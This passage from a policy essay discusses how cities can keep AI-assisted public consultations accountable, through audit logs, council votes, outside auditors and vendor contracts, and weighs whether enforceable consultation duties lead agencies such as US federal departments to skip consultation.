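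A useful log starts from the arguments people made rather than the changes. For the argument about midnight shifts, it would link to the original submissions, the passage in the council's report, the check with the hospital and the minutes of the discussion. It would also record what changed, or why nothing did, and whether any change was already in an earlier draft. The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* similarly calls for audit trails that link themes to people's exact words. The city would need to remove personal details, since a hospital might recognize an employee from her shift and route.

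A stronger mandate can require the council to carry out a consultation's result, or at least vote on it. Font and colleagues' Spanish data offer some support for this approach, since proposals from participatory budgets did much better than others, while having an official participation plan made no detectable difference. Committing money may therefore matter more than making a general promise to listen, though cities didn't choose their procedures at random.

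Binding a city to the number of responses would be risky, because people choose whether to respond and fake submissions can outnumber real ones. A safer rule would require the council to vote separately and in public on keeping the late buses, with the evidence and staff's answer in front of it. Councillors could still reject the option within a minute, but they couldn't claim that it had never come up.

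An auditor could test the software by swapping its inputs, and study the council by comparing its final decision with a sealed provisional one. Simpler checks also help. The OECD describes a public-sector project in which staff manually reviewed submissions and checked AI summaries against their sources. An outside auditor would have less reason than staff to overlook mistakes, provided the city can't easily replace an auditor who finds them. The auditor should publish the findings before the council votes, while the city can still correct an omission.

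A contract could bar the vendor from using residents' ratings to train models, choose which letters to send or earn bonuses. To learn when an interviewer was confusing or rude, the city could send complaints to a separate team and ask residents specific questions, such as whether the summary was accurate and whether they could correct it. The contract would remove only some of the pressure to please residents, since vendors may build on general-purpose models that other companies trained on people's ratings. Nobody has yet tested whether such a contract makes consultations more responsive.

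Reporting back to consultees has uncertain effects. In Esaiasson and colleagues' Swedish scenario, reading that politicians had listened made people more willing to comply, but in Golden and colleagues' experiment in Pakistan, politicians' follow-up calls made no clear difference. Neither study tested whether reporting back makes officials more likely to change a decision. The main argument for answers and logs is therefore that they make it easier to catch a body that ignores evidence.

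### Would bodies consult less?

If consulting creates enforceable duties, some bodies may decide not to consult. In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services ended its 1971 policy of inviting comments on some rules even when the law didn't require it. The department said the extra obligations were costly and reduced its flexibility. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, also cite an estimate that the administration skipped the comment process for about 31% of its final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025.

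That figure has no earlier period for comparison, so it can't show that agencies were consulting less than before. The basic duty to consult dates from 1946, so it can't alone explain a change in 2025. Hart-Curran and Kranz attribute the avoidance largely to the administration's wish to deregulate quickly. But the health department's explanation shows that the burden of consulting can influence whether agencies do it.

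Lawmakers can make consultation harder to avoid by requiring it for specific kinds of decision. If the law requires consultation before a city closes any bus route, the city can't legally close one without asking the public. Governments may still try to avoid consultation by claiming an exemption. In 2026 a US court struck down parts of an immigration rule after finding that the government had wrongly claimed it was exempt from public comment, though the government has appealed. Agencies can also issue a rule first and take comments later. One study cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz found that about 60% of these "interim" rules since the early 1990s never reached the final version, in which the agency would have answered the comments.

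In 2025 the Court of Appeal in England held that a body voluntarily seeking views on a fairly developed proposal doesn't always have to meet the Gunning principles, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025). This lets officials test ideas without fearing a lawsuit over every meeting, but it might also tempt a city to call 1,000 AI interviews "engagement" and claim that no duty applies. A sensible rule would base the duty on what the city led people to expect, whatever it called the exercise.

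AI weakens the objection about cost, because software can help staff group arguments, find evidence and draft answers. But Aida warns that easier compliance could preserve procedures that have lost their value, with software writing both the comments and the replies. Officials might also use the time they save to issue more rules. The Transportation Department's general counsel reportedly said of AI-drafted rules, "We want good enough. We're flooding the zone," according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

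Consulting less would sometimes do little harm. If a city has already made its decision and no evidence could change it, skipping the consultation spares residents the trouble of writing. The loss is serious when officials wrongly believe that they have nothing to learn. The bus planners thought their daily passenger totals were enough, so they might well have skipped an optional consultation and never heard about the midnight shifts.
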